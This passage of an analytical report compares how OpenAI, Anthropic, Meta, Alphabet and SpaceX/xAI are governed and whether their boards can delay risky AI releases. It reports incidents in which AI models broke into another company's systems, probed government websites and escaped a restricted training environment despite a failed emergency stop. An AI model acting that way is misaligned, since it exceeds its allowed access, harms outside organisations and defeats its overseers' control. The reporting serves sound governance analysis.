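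The directors do not personally receive this money, and the mission-only rule forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests. But the Foundation is a stockholder and uses its profits to pay for medical research. A director could sincerely believe that a quick release serves the mission because it will finance more cures.

The release calculation shows the error in this reasoning. The Foundation would receive 26% of the owners' gain from a successful release and bear 26% of their loss in a catastrophe. Because its share of both is the same, a foundation that looked only at its own wealth would accept the profit board's risk of about 2%, not the mission board's 0.1%. The owners' gain already includes the money for medical research, so counting it again would be a mistake.

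The warrant could make the Foundation even less cautious. It will give the Foundation more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of almost 17% a year. Suppose a cautious strategy would certainly raise the price eightfold, while a risky one would raise it either twelvefold or twofold with equal chances. The risky strategy is worse on average, but only it could earn the Foundation the extra shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will bias the SSC toward speed. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so the size of the incentive is unknown.

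The Foundation could reduce its dependence by selling some of its shares and buying a broad mix of other investments. It would keep its right to appoint directors, which comes from a separate class of stock. But other shareholders could remove a director more easily. If the Foundation sold half its stake, they would need about 77% of their combined shares to do so, instead of 90%.

### The committee's use of its powers

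The best evidence that the SSC restrains the company is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. *Not For Private Gain* quotes him as saying that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more information had also caused delays on many other occasions. He testified that nobody had pushed back.

Two formal requests are not trivial. If OpenAI released about six frontier models a year, the typical pace for a leading developer, it released around ten between September 2024 and the testimony, and the SSC formally delayed about one in five of them. Kolter was defending his own committee's record, but he was testifying under oath.

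The lack of resistance is harder to interpret, because managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for short delays that mattered little to the company. Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI learned in the extra time. His testimony at least shows that directors can slow a release without provoking a revolt like the one that followed Altman's dismissal.

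### The July 2026 incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks. On June 27 they connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After a server crashed on July 4, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing three days later. It has acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

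The SSC could not have prevented the incident by halting a release, because nobody had proposed one. But it has authority over the company's safety practices during development, so the tests were within its remit. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. If nobody had, the company's reporting failed, but if the committee knew and let the tests continue, its judgment is open to question.

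OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. It told Fortune (2026) that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", and it published a technical report in August. The committee's role before the incident is not on record. If the committee had approved the testing practices, it would have been reviewing its own oversight, which is a reason to want an outside investigation as well. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a brief outside investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report.

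Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). California's attorney general, who can enforce the 2025 commitments, also began an investigation.

Not For Private Gain lists the company as potentially in breach of the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. The evidence for a breach is thin. Staff made the known decisions, and they may have misjudged the danger without thinking about shareholders. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during the year, though the campaigners consider OpenAI's case the most serious. The incident is better evidence that a rule about directors' motives has little effect when the directors may not know what is happening.

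### Two pauses in training

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the training of its most advanced models and moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's own set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28.

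The critics give OpenAI some credit for slowing down, but they argue that it should have had safeguards ready. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so since April 2025. The framework also did not mention the SSC's power to halt a model that passes the company's thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a separate framework to comply with Californian and European rules. The company can be penalized for breaking that framework, but it leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, so regulators would find this stronger promise harder to enforce.

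The critics have weaker evidence for their claim that OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, and *OpenAI Report Card* repeats the claim as fact. OpenAI disputes it and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public learned of the pause nearly a week after it began. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* places the announcement hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The company's incident report linked the pause to a different event, a model's escape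 from a restricted training environment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. An emergency stop also failed.

That failure matters to the SSC because an order to halt a model has no effect if the company cannot carry it out. By November, OpenAI reported that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

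OpenAI announced both pauses in the company's name, and it is unclear whether the SSC ordered them, approved them or learned of them afterwards. If the committee insisted on them, they are evidence that nonprofit control works. If management stopped training on its own, the pauses are evidence about Altman and his colleagues rather than about the structure, since a different chief executive might have carried on.

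### Whether the mission changed the outcome

Lévesque (2026) reaches a harsher judgment in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, which compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. She argues that leading AI companies need so much capital that they put money ahead of their mission whenever the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. OpenAI's history supports part of this argument, since the need for capital led it to create a profit-making business in 2019 and to remove the profit caps in 2025.

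The committee's delays and the two pauses are evidence against the claim that profit always comes first, but a careful board seeking profit might have made the same decisions. A developer whose models break into other companies' systems faces lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, so its owners would gain from an 11-day pause that prevented a second break-in. The same is true of Altman's decision to postpone a stock market listing, which he attributed partly to safety. Better evidence that safety can override profit would be a case in which the SSC delayed a model to protect outsiders, at a large cost to shareholders and against management's advice. Kolter's testimony that nobody pushed back suggests there had been no such case by May 2026.

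OpenAI can fairly say that it has tightened its procedures since the summer. During the September pause, it proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares the ideal version of this documentation to the structured safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that AI developers cannot yet match that rigor. The company also urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

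In November, OpenAI began letting four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. These assessors could give the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a source of information that does not depend on the chief executive, which the directors lacked in 2023. To do that, they would need to report bad news directly to the committee, not only to the managers who arranged their access.

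### The missing mission report

The memorandum requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found in September that none had appeared, and it is unclear whether the company has published one since.

The campaigners want the report to explain what the SSC knew before the July incident, when it has delayed or halted models, and what staff and money it has. They also ask whether the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, and how OpenAI would honor its charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI has good reason to keep some security details private, but publishing the dates of the committee's formal requests or the size of its staff would let the public and the attorneys general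 check whether the Foundation is doing its job, without helping an attacker or a competitor.

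## Anthropic: a listed company whose board majority is chosen by a trust

Anthropic also has a mission board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the directors and, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, gains nothing when the company becomes more valuable. The trust holds a single share, which pays no dividends. It divides power with Anthropic's founders, who control a majority of the general shareholder vote. Investors who bought shares in the November 2026 listing cannot outvote either the trust or the founders.

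### How votes become board seats

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 divides its stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including on the other three directors | None |
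| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners | Generally none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Only the trust votes on its four board seats. The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to the other three seats and to general matters such as shareholder proposals. Together, the trust and the founders can elect the whole board, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Anthropic warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" in a shareholder vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

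The seven founders behind the Class F share are Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic still describes Ben Mann as a co-founder but left him out of the group, as Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the share. If no four agree, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the result.

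The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the group for 90 days. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could still direct 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but doing so would not reduce the group's voting power.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the Class F share lapses. Shareholders could then replace only part of the board each year, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would keep its four seats because the Class T share has no expiration date.

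In August 2026, three years after the trust was created, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes, partly to protect its leaders from outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

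Before the listing, those investors elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, through their preferred stock, the kind that start-ups usually sell to investors. Common shareholders elected the two Amodeis. Both details come from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The founders' share now determines who fills all three seats.

Investors may have expected to do well anyway. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on US technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. However, founders of unusually promising companies can more easily demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the higher returns.

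### The trust's design and members

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. It wanted directors to balance profit and mission well at "key junctures", when it expected the company's decisions to have consequences far beyond the company. Most private trusts benefit particular people, such as someone's children, who can sue a careless trustee. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the LTBT is a purpose trust, which trustees manage for a stated goal. Under the original agreement, Anthropic could enforce the trust's terms, and so could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough.

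The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the board later grew to seven, and the trust reached a majority on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis.

That majority lasted less than seven weeks. Jay Kreps, another trust-elected director, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, as loops noted. His resignation left the board with three trust-elected directors and three others, and Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

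The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 they had four members and a vacancy, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organization.
- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security.
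- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize in economics.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and belongs to a group that advises the US government on defense and technology.

Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the company wants from trustees, but none of these four trustees made a career in it. The five original trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who left the trust in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

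The directors chosen by the trust do not fill the gap. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, they included Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee. As a drug company's chief executive, Narasimhan knows a lot about testing a dangerous product before selling it, but detecting hidden aims in an AI model is a different problem. The Amodeis know far more about AI than these directors do, so the board may depend heavily on the executives it oversees.

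The trustees don't need to evaluate models themselves, since their main job is to choose directors and give advice. Bernanke has seen experts misjudge a danger to the whole economy, and Stubbs has spent decades weighing uncertain technical evidence. That experience may help them notice when a specialist is overconfident. But someone independent still has to recognize a weak safety argument, as the research group METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Appointing an AI safety researcher to the vacant trustee seat would be an easy improvement.

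### How independent the trustees are

The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors, according to the company's announcement of Bernanke's appointment (Anthropic, 2026). They would therefore lose no money if a delay cut the company's value. The founders would, and even sincere people can find reasons to avoid a large personal loss. Each of the seven founders owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. If a delay cut the company's value by $8 billion, each founder would lose about $110 million, or more than $20 million counting only the fifth of the shares that he or she plans to keep.

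The trust also avoids a problem at OpenAI, whose foundation needs a high share price because it pays for its charitable work from its stake in the company. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that is separate from the trust, so the people who choose most of its directors do not have that need. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund may support charities and people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lost their jobs to it.

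Trustees can still have reasons to please the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he neglected his duties as a trustee. But trustees who can move straight into well-paid jobs at the company have a financial interest in it, even if they own no shares. A waiting period of several years would reduce the problem.

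The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law program on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Because trustees choose their successors, the founders' early influence could last a long time, though it has probably weakened now that only Shah remains from the original group.

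The founders also influence the board more directly. Because the trust controls most of the seats, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. The company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, whose usual job is to find and assess board candidates. The trust can still elect whomever it likes to its four seats, so her position matters most for the other three.

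### A dispute over delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a profitable model. The trustees want two more months of testing, which would cost shareholders $8 billion, but the founders want to release the model now.

The trustees cannot order the delay. The prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, as Popular AI notes, so they would have to work through the board. If all four trust-elected directors supported the delay, they would outvote the founders' three directors, but they would lose if one of the four switched sides. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote would be tied, and under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie.

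The trust can replace directors who disagree with it, which formally gives it the final say. In practice, replacing them may be too slow, since the trust left Kreps's seat empty for months and a company can release a model in a day. The directors also owe their duties to the company rather than to the trustees, so a conscientious director might refuse to follow the trustees' wishes.

The trustees may not learn of a dangerous release in time. Before the listing, the charter required the company to notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Releasing a model to customers might not have counted as a transfer, because customers get access to the model without receiving the model itself. In that case, the trustees would have depended on a director or executive to warn them.

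It is also unclear who decides whether to release a model if the board does nothing. Frazier said he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for the board to decide on the release of a dangerous model. The chief executive would probably decide by default. Anyone who wanted to stop a release would then have to organize a majority quickly, while those who favored it could wait.

The trust's directors might instead want to release a model to speed up medical research, while the founders thought it too dangerous. The founders' 50.1% doesn't count in choosing the trust's directors, so the board majority could order the release and dismiss Dario Amodei if he refused. The board would still need engineers to carry out the order, and the revolt at OpenAI in 2023 showed how quickly a board can lose its employees' cooperation.

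Employees have no formal vote on a release. Their Class E shares give them a vote only on certain matters, and anyone who joins a competitor loses the shares, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The prospect of losing them would do little to prevent a walkout, because Class E shares pay nothing. Employees could therefore threaten to resign, which could force the founders to accept a delay or the trust's directors to abandon one.

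Public shareholders would have the least influence. They could not outvote united founders, and even if the founders were split, a shareholder vote would not remove the trust's directors. Those with enough stock could sue, but a court would be unlikely to overrule a board that had considered the evidence and acted in good faith.

Business partners may have more influence than public shareholders, even though their shares generally carry no votes. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. A long delay could make Anthropic miss a target just when it needed the money. Anthropic redacted the targets from the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how long a delay would cause it to miss one.

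### Overruling the trust

Before the listing, a large majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic a better model than OpenAI for this reason, though they did not think it removed the conflict between profit and mission.

The thresholds for amending the trust's powers changed over time. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, a machine-generated summary of an earlier charter, lists two routes. One required 85% of the voting power, so holders of just over 15% could block it. The other had several conditions, including the support of 75% of the founders' voting stock.

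By September 2026 the charter no longer gave shareholders a way to overrule the trust. They could turn the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. loops inferred that any remaining power to overrule the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also criticized the trust's undisclosed terms.

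Four days later Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus. The complaint that the company keeps the main terms secret is no longer fair, but critics can still ask why it took three years to publish them.

According to KSL, the prospectus provides for changes to the structure to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone not bound by Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions offer weaker protection than the trust, because directors of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion in balancing profit and mission.

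Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure would require substantial agreement among several parties. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has moved the kill switch from outside investors to insiders. Fried and Reiter valued the switch because it protected investors from reckless trustees. Public shareholders now have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they would need the founders' help to use it. The trustees have less to fear from public shareholders, but they still have reason not to anger the founders and staff at the same time.

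Employees own a large part of the company, so they have a financial interest in avoiding a costly delay. They might accept a two-month delay from founders they trust but oppose the same delay if it came from four part-time trustees. The founders could also easily present the trust's removal as protecting the mission from people who did not understand AI.

The structure is strongest when the founders and the trustees both favor caution. At an ordinary company, an activist investor could buy 10% of the shares, persuade the large funds and replace directors who kept delaying models, but the same campaign at Anthropic could not win a single seat. A buyer who wanted to take over the company and abandon its safety work would have to persuade or get around both the founders and the trust. For a developer that expects hard choices about dangerous models, this is a considerable advantage over ordinary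 shareholder control.

### What Anthropic told investors about profit and mission

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its directors have a duty to balance profit with the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects. It says the trust's job is to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances" its goals. Investors therefore have notice that the company might give up some profit for its mission, but they have no formula for how much.

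This differs from OpenAI's rule that, on safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission. Anthropic's directors would have to consider the $8 billion loss to shareholders, although they could still decide that the delay was worth it. In the release calculation, two more months of testing were worth about $500 billion to society, which would clearly outweigh the loss. The two rules could lead to different decisions if the benefit of more testing were small or very uncertain.

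Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats AI alignment mostly as a routine problem. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals do not, but will not slow its frontier development unilaterally.

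He also describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. He says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A board that accepts this prediction will find it hard to stop the work, even if the trustees consider it the most dangerous thing the company does.

Anthropic's prospectus says little about how much money the company might give up for safety. Companies have good reason to write dull prospectuses, since investors can sue over exaggerated promises. But a clear warning that Anthropic might one day give up tens of billions of dollars for safety would have made that decision easier, because shareholders who had read it could hardly claim that the company had misled them. Without that warning, future directors may have one more reason to hesitate before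 making such a decision.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress toward five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic promises to publish the report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. The company assesses its own progress, but the report ends with a commentary by the trust.

That commentary could become useful because trustees worried about a decision may need an option between advising executives in private and replacing directors. A paragraph of public criticism would warn investors, employees and regulators without starting a fight for control of the company.

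### The trust's record

The trust is not publicly known to have changed any decision about a model. Its visible record is one of appointments, including the directors who gave it a board majority in April and the trustees who joined in 2026. It also left one of its board seats vacant for months while the company prepared for the largest stock market listing in history.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the trust has no influence. Trustees advise Anthropic's leaders in private, so they may change a plan before anyone outside hears of it. Nobody has questioned them under oath, and OpenAI's SSC would look equally inactive if its chair, testifying in a lawsuit, had not described two formal requests to delay models.

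The trust may also have had little to correct. Anthropic's executives say they have made sacrifices for safety, such as delaying the Mythos model and filtering requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the trustees agreed with these choices, they had no reason to intervene. In that case, the choices are evidence of the founders' values rather than the trust's power, and other executives might choose differently.

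The trust will be most important after the founders leave. Their 50.1% of the vote will lapse, and the trust will still choose four directors while Class A holders elect the other three. By then Anthropic's models will probably be far more capable, and the trustees may have to restrain executives who never shared the founders' fears. This would be easier if the trustees had already used their powers in smaller disputes, and if directors and staff were used to hearing from them.

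## Developers controlled by founders or a parent company

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX all have profit boards, but they differ in whether anyone can overrule the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk run their companies and control most of the votes, so neither has to fear dismissal. Alphabet's founders hold about half of its votes but no longer run it, so its chief executive has to answer to them.

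| Company | Who can replace the chief executive | Who reviews model releases |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace the board | A leadership team inside the company |
| Alphabet | The board, whose members the founders can largely choose | Google DeepMind's internal councils, though it is unclear who can halt a release |
| SpaceX | Only Musk, through his Class B shares | No published procedure ties test results to releases |

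### Meta

Zuckerberg has 61% of Meta's votes but owns only about 13% of the company, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal. Another proposal, to phase out his extra votes, won 26.5% of the vote in May 2026, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast 61% of the votes and opposed the proposal, about two-thirds of the other votes supported it.

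Those shareholders were much less interested in controlling AI. A proposal on oversight of the data Meta uses for AI won 10.2% of the vote, and one on data protection and AI chatbots won 6.6%. By the same arithmetic, they won about 26% and 17% of the other votes. Some shareholders may have disliked the wording, and neither proposal concerned catastrophic risk. Still, the votes give little reason to think Meta would be more careful with AI if its ordinary shareholders were in charge.

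According to Boardroom Alpha, a corporate governance data firm, Meta's management argues that the share structure lets it focus on the long term, and that a lead independent director and independent committees provide oversight. Those directors can question Zuckerberg, but they need his votes to keep their seats. Meta's February 2025 safety framework lets a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require more precautions. The team's members ultimately work for Zuckerberg, and Meta has no equivalent of the OpenAI committee that can halt a release over management's objections.

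### Alphabet and Google DeepMind

Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of their Alphabet votes through shares that carry ten votes each. In 2019 they made Sundar Pichai chief executive, and he has no comparable block of votes. The founders could support the board in replacing a chief executive who misjudged a danger, or one they considered too cautious.

Google DeepMind's leaders have less independence than the directors of Ben & Jerry's once had. Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board but never named its members. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for more autonomy. They proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks.

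DeepMind had little to bargain with when it sought independence, since Google already owned its shares and paid for its research. Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, won its independent board before its sale, when Unilever still needed its agreement. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, so the researchers who had wanted independence became responsible for the models in Google's products.

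Google DeepMind has described two internal councils that review its work, both led by its own staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found it unclear which body could halt a release independently of the company's executives. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter controls on AI, recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits.

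Belonging to a large parent can make a developer more careful. In the release calculation, the owners of a company worth $1 trillion would accept a 2% risk of catastrophe to earn $20 billion. A parent worth $4 trillion would accept only about 0.5%, because the disaster would also destroy its other businesses. However, limited liability may protect a parent as a shareholder. If it could lose only a subsidiary worth $500 billion, it would accept a 3.8% risk. This protection would probably do little for Alphabet, because Google sells the models under its own name.

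### SpaceX and xAI

Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when the company filed to list its shares, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A* explains that he can elect most of the board through his Class B shares and the rest through his overall majority. Only the Class B shares can remove him, so some investors objected in a letter quoted by Fortune that "as a mathematical matter" Musk would have to vote against himself to lose his job.

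Musk founded xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that includes a public mission. In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, accusing it of abandoning its own mission. xAI merged with his social network X in 2025, and SpaceX took it over the following year.

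OpenAI had to make commitments to two attorneys general before it could restructure, but xAI needed only its owners' consent to drop its public benefit status. A controlling founder may be able to make that decision alone. Nobody has shown that the change affected any of xAI's models, and its directors could have made most of the same choices under the earlier form.

The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. xAI had promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that a draft of xAI's safety framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds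 for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month after Grok 4's release, omitted the thresholds.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek also began without outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded. This independence has not led DeepSeek to publish a safety framework, though Chinese regulation also affects what it publishes. It received a failing grade in the Index.

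### What founder control changes

A founder who controls the shareholder votes can disregard poor quarterly results. SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. The 2025 loss exceeded the whole company's net loss of $4.9 billion, but no other shareholder could remove Musk over it. Such a founder has less reason to make the cuts that researchers have found companies make near earnings targets and vesting dates. He could also fund years of safety research, but nobody can require him to.

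The founder also bears only part of the cost of his decisions. Suppose beating a rival is worth $2 billion to a founder personally, but doing so requires a hasty release that costs shareholders $10 billion on average. A founder with 13% of the shares, like Zuckerberg, would lose $1.3 billion and go ahead. A founder with 42%, the stake the letter attributed to Musk, would lose $4.2 billion and hold back. A small stake can also make caution cheaper for the founder. If a delay for safety cost shareholders $8 billion, a founder with 13% would bear about $1 billion of it.

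Founder control also removes a check on mistakes. If seven directors each have a 20% chance of badly underestimating a danger, judge independently and decide by majority, the board makes this mistake about 3% of the time. An equally fallible founder who decides alone makes it 20% of the time. Much of the board's advantage disappears if the directors owe their seats to the founder and defer to him.

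A founder could understand a new danger better than an ordinary board. If each of seven directors independently had a 60% chance of missing it, a majority would miss it 71% of the time. A well-informed founder could order a delay without having to persuade anyone, which is an important advantage if the danger is urgent. But a different founder could use the same power to prevent the delay.

A founder's statements about AI risk are a poor guide to how he will use this power. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared that AI could become dangerous. In March 2023 he signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, in support of a six-month pause in training developers' most powerful models. He founded xAI the same month, and the institute now gives xAI a failing grade.

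Governments may provide some of the missing outside check. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, but SpaceX's AI segment lost that much about every 52 minutes in early 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would also let the government block dangerous models, which would matter most at a company where nobody inside can overrule the founder.

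### Returns on multi-class shares

Investors have grown used to founder control. Ritter (2026) reports in *Initial Public Offerings* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had multi-class shares, compared with 18 of 261 in 2000. He also compares the returns on new listings from 1980 to 2024 with those on established companies of similar size and valuation. The table shows the average difference over three years, in percentage points.

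| | Multi-class shares | One class of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | +18.6 | −2.4 |
| Other companies | −12.1 | −13.8 |

The figures are evidence against the claim that investors usually lose money when they give up control, at least in technology. But if extra votes made companies better run, the benefit would probably also appear in other industries, where the difference is only 1.7 points. A more likely explanation is that founders of promising companies were able to demand extra votes. The technology average also rests on only 309 multi-class companies, so a few very large successes could account for much of it.

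Ritter's data contain nothing about safety, and they stop after three years, when most founders are still in charge and few have had time to decline or lose interest.

### Whether owners make a difference to safety

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The AI Safety Index's seven reviewers also considered the developers' test results, transparency and conduct, using evidence up to June 3, 2026.

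| Developer | Who chooses most directors | Framework score | Score for governance alone | Place in the Index, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust | 34% | 49% | 1st |
| OpenAI | A foundation | 33% | 35% | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company | 20% | 12% | 3rd |
| Meta | Its founder | 21% | 15% | 4th |
| xAI | Its founder | 16% | 16% | 7th |

The two developers with mission boards take the top two of five places in both assessments. If ownership made no difference, there would still be a one in ten chance of that result in a single assessment. The second assessment adds less evidence than it seems to, because it grades the same companies and relies partly on the same documents.

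The ranking also varies by category. Meta scored 27% for analyzing and evaluating risk, ahead of Anthropic's 21%. Developers with mission boards scored highest on precautions and governance. The governance score is partly circular as evidence about ownership, because board oversight is one of its criteria.

A framework shows only what a developer has promised, and better promises can be easy to make. The Emirati company G42 came third, with 24%, after SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped it write its framework. A developer could score 54% by copying the best provision on each criterion from its peers. The scores also predate the weaker policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

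Developers with the same kind of board can score very differently on the Index. On a scale from 0 to 4, Anthropic received 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that xAI received 0.65. Google DeepMind's score was much closer to OpenAI's than to xAI's.

A developer's ranking can also change while the same person controls it. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Because these four companies have very different owners, competition explains the changes to their pledges better than ownership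 does.

### How often models cheat

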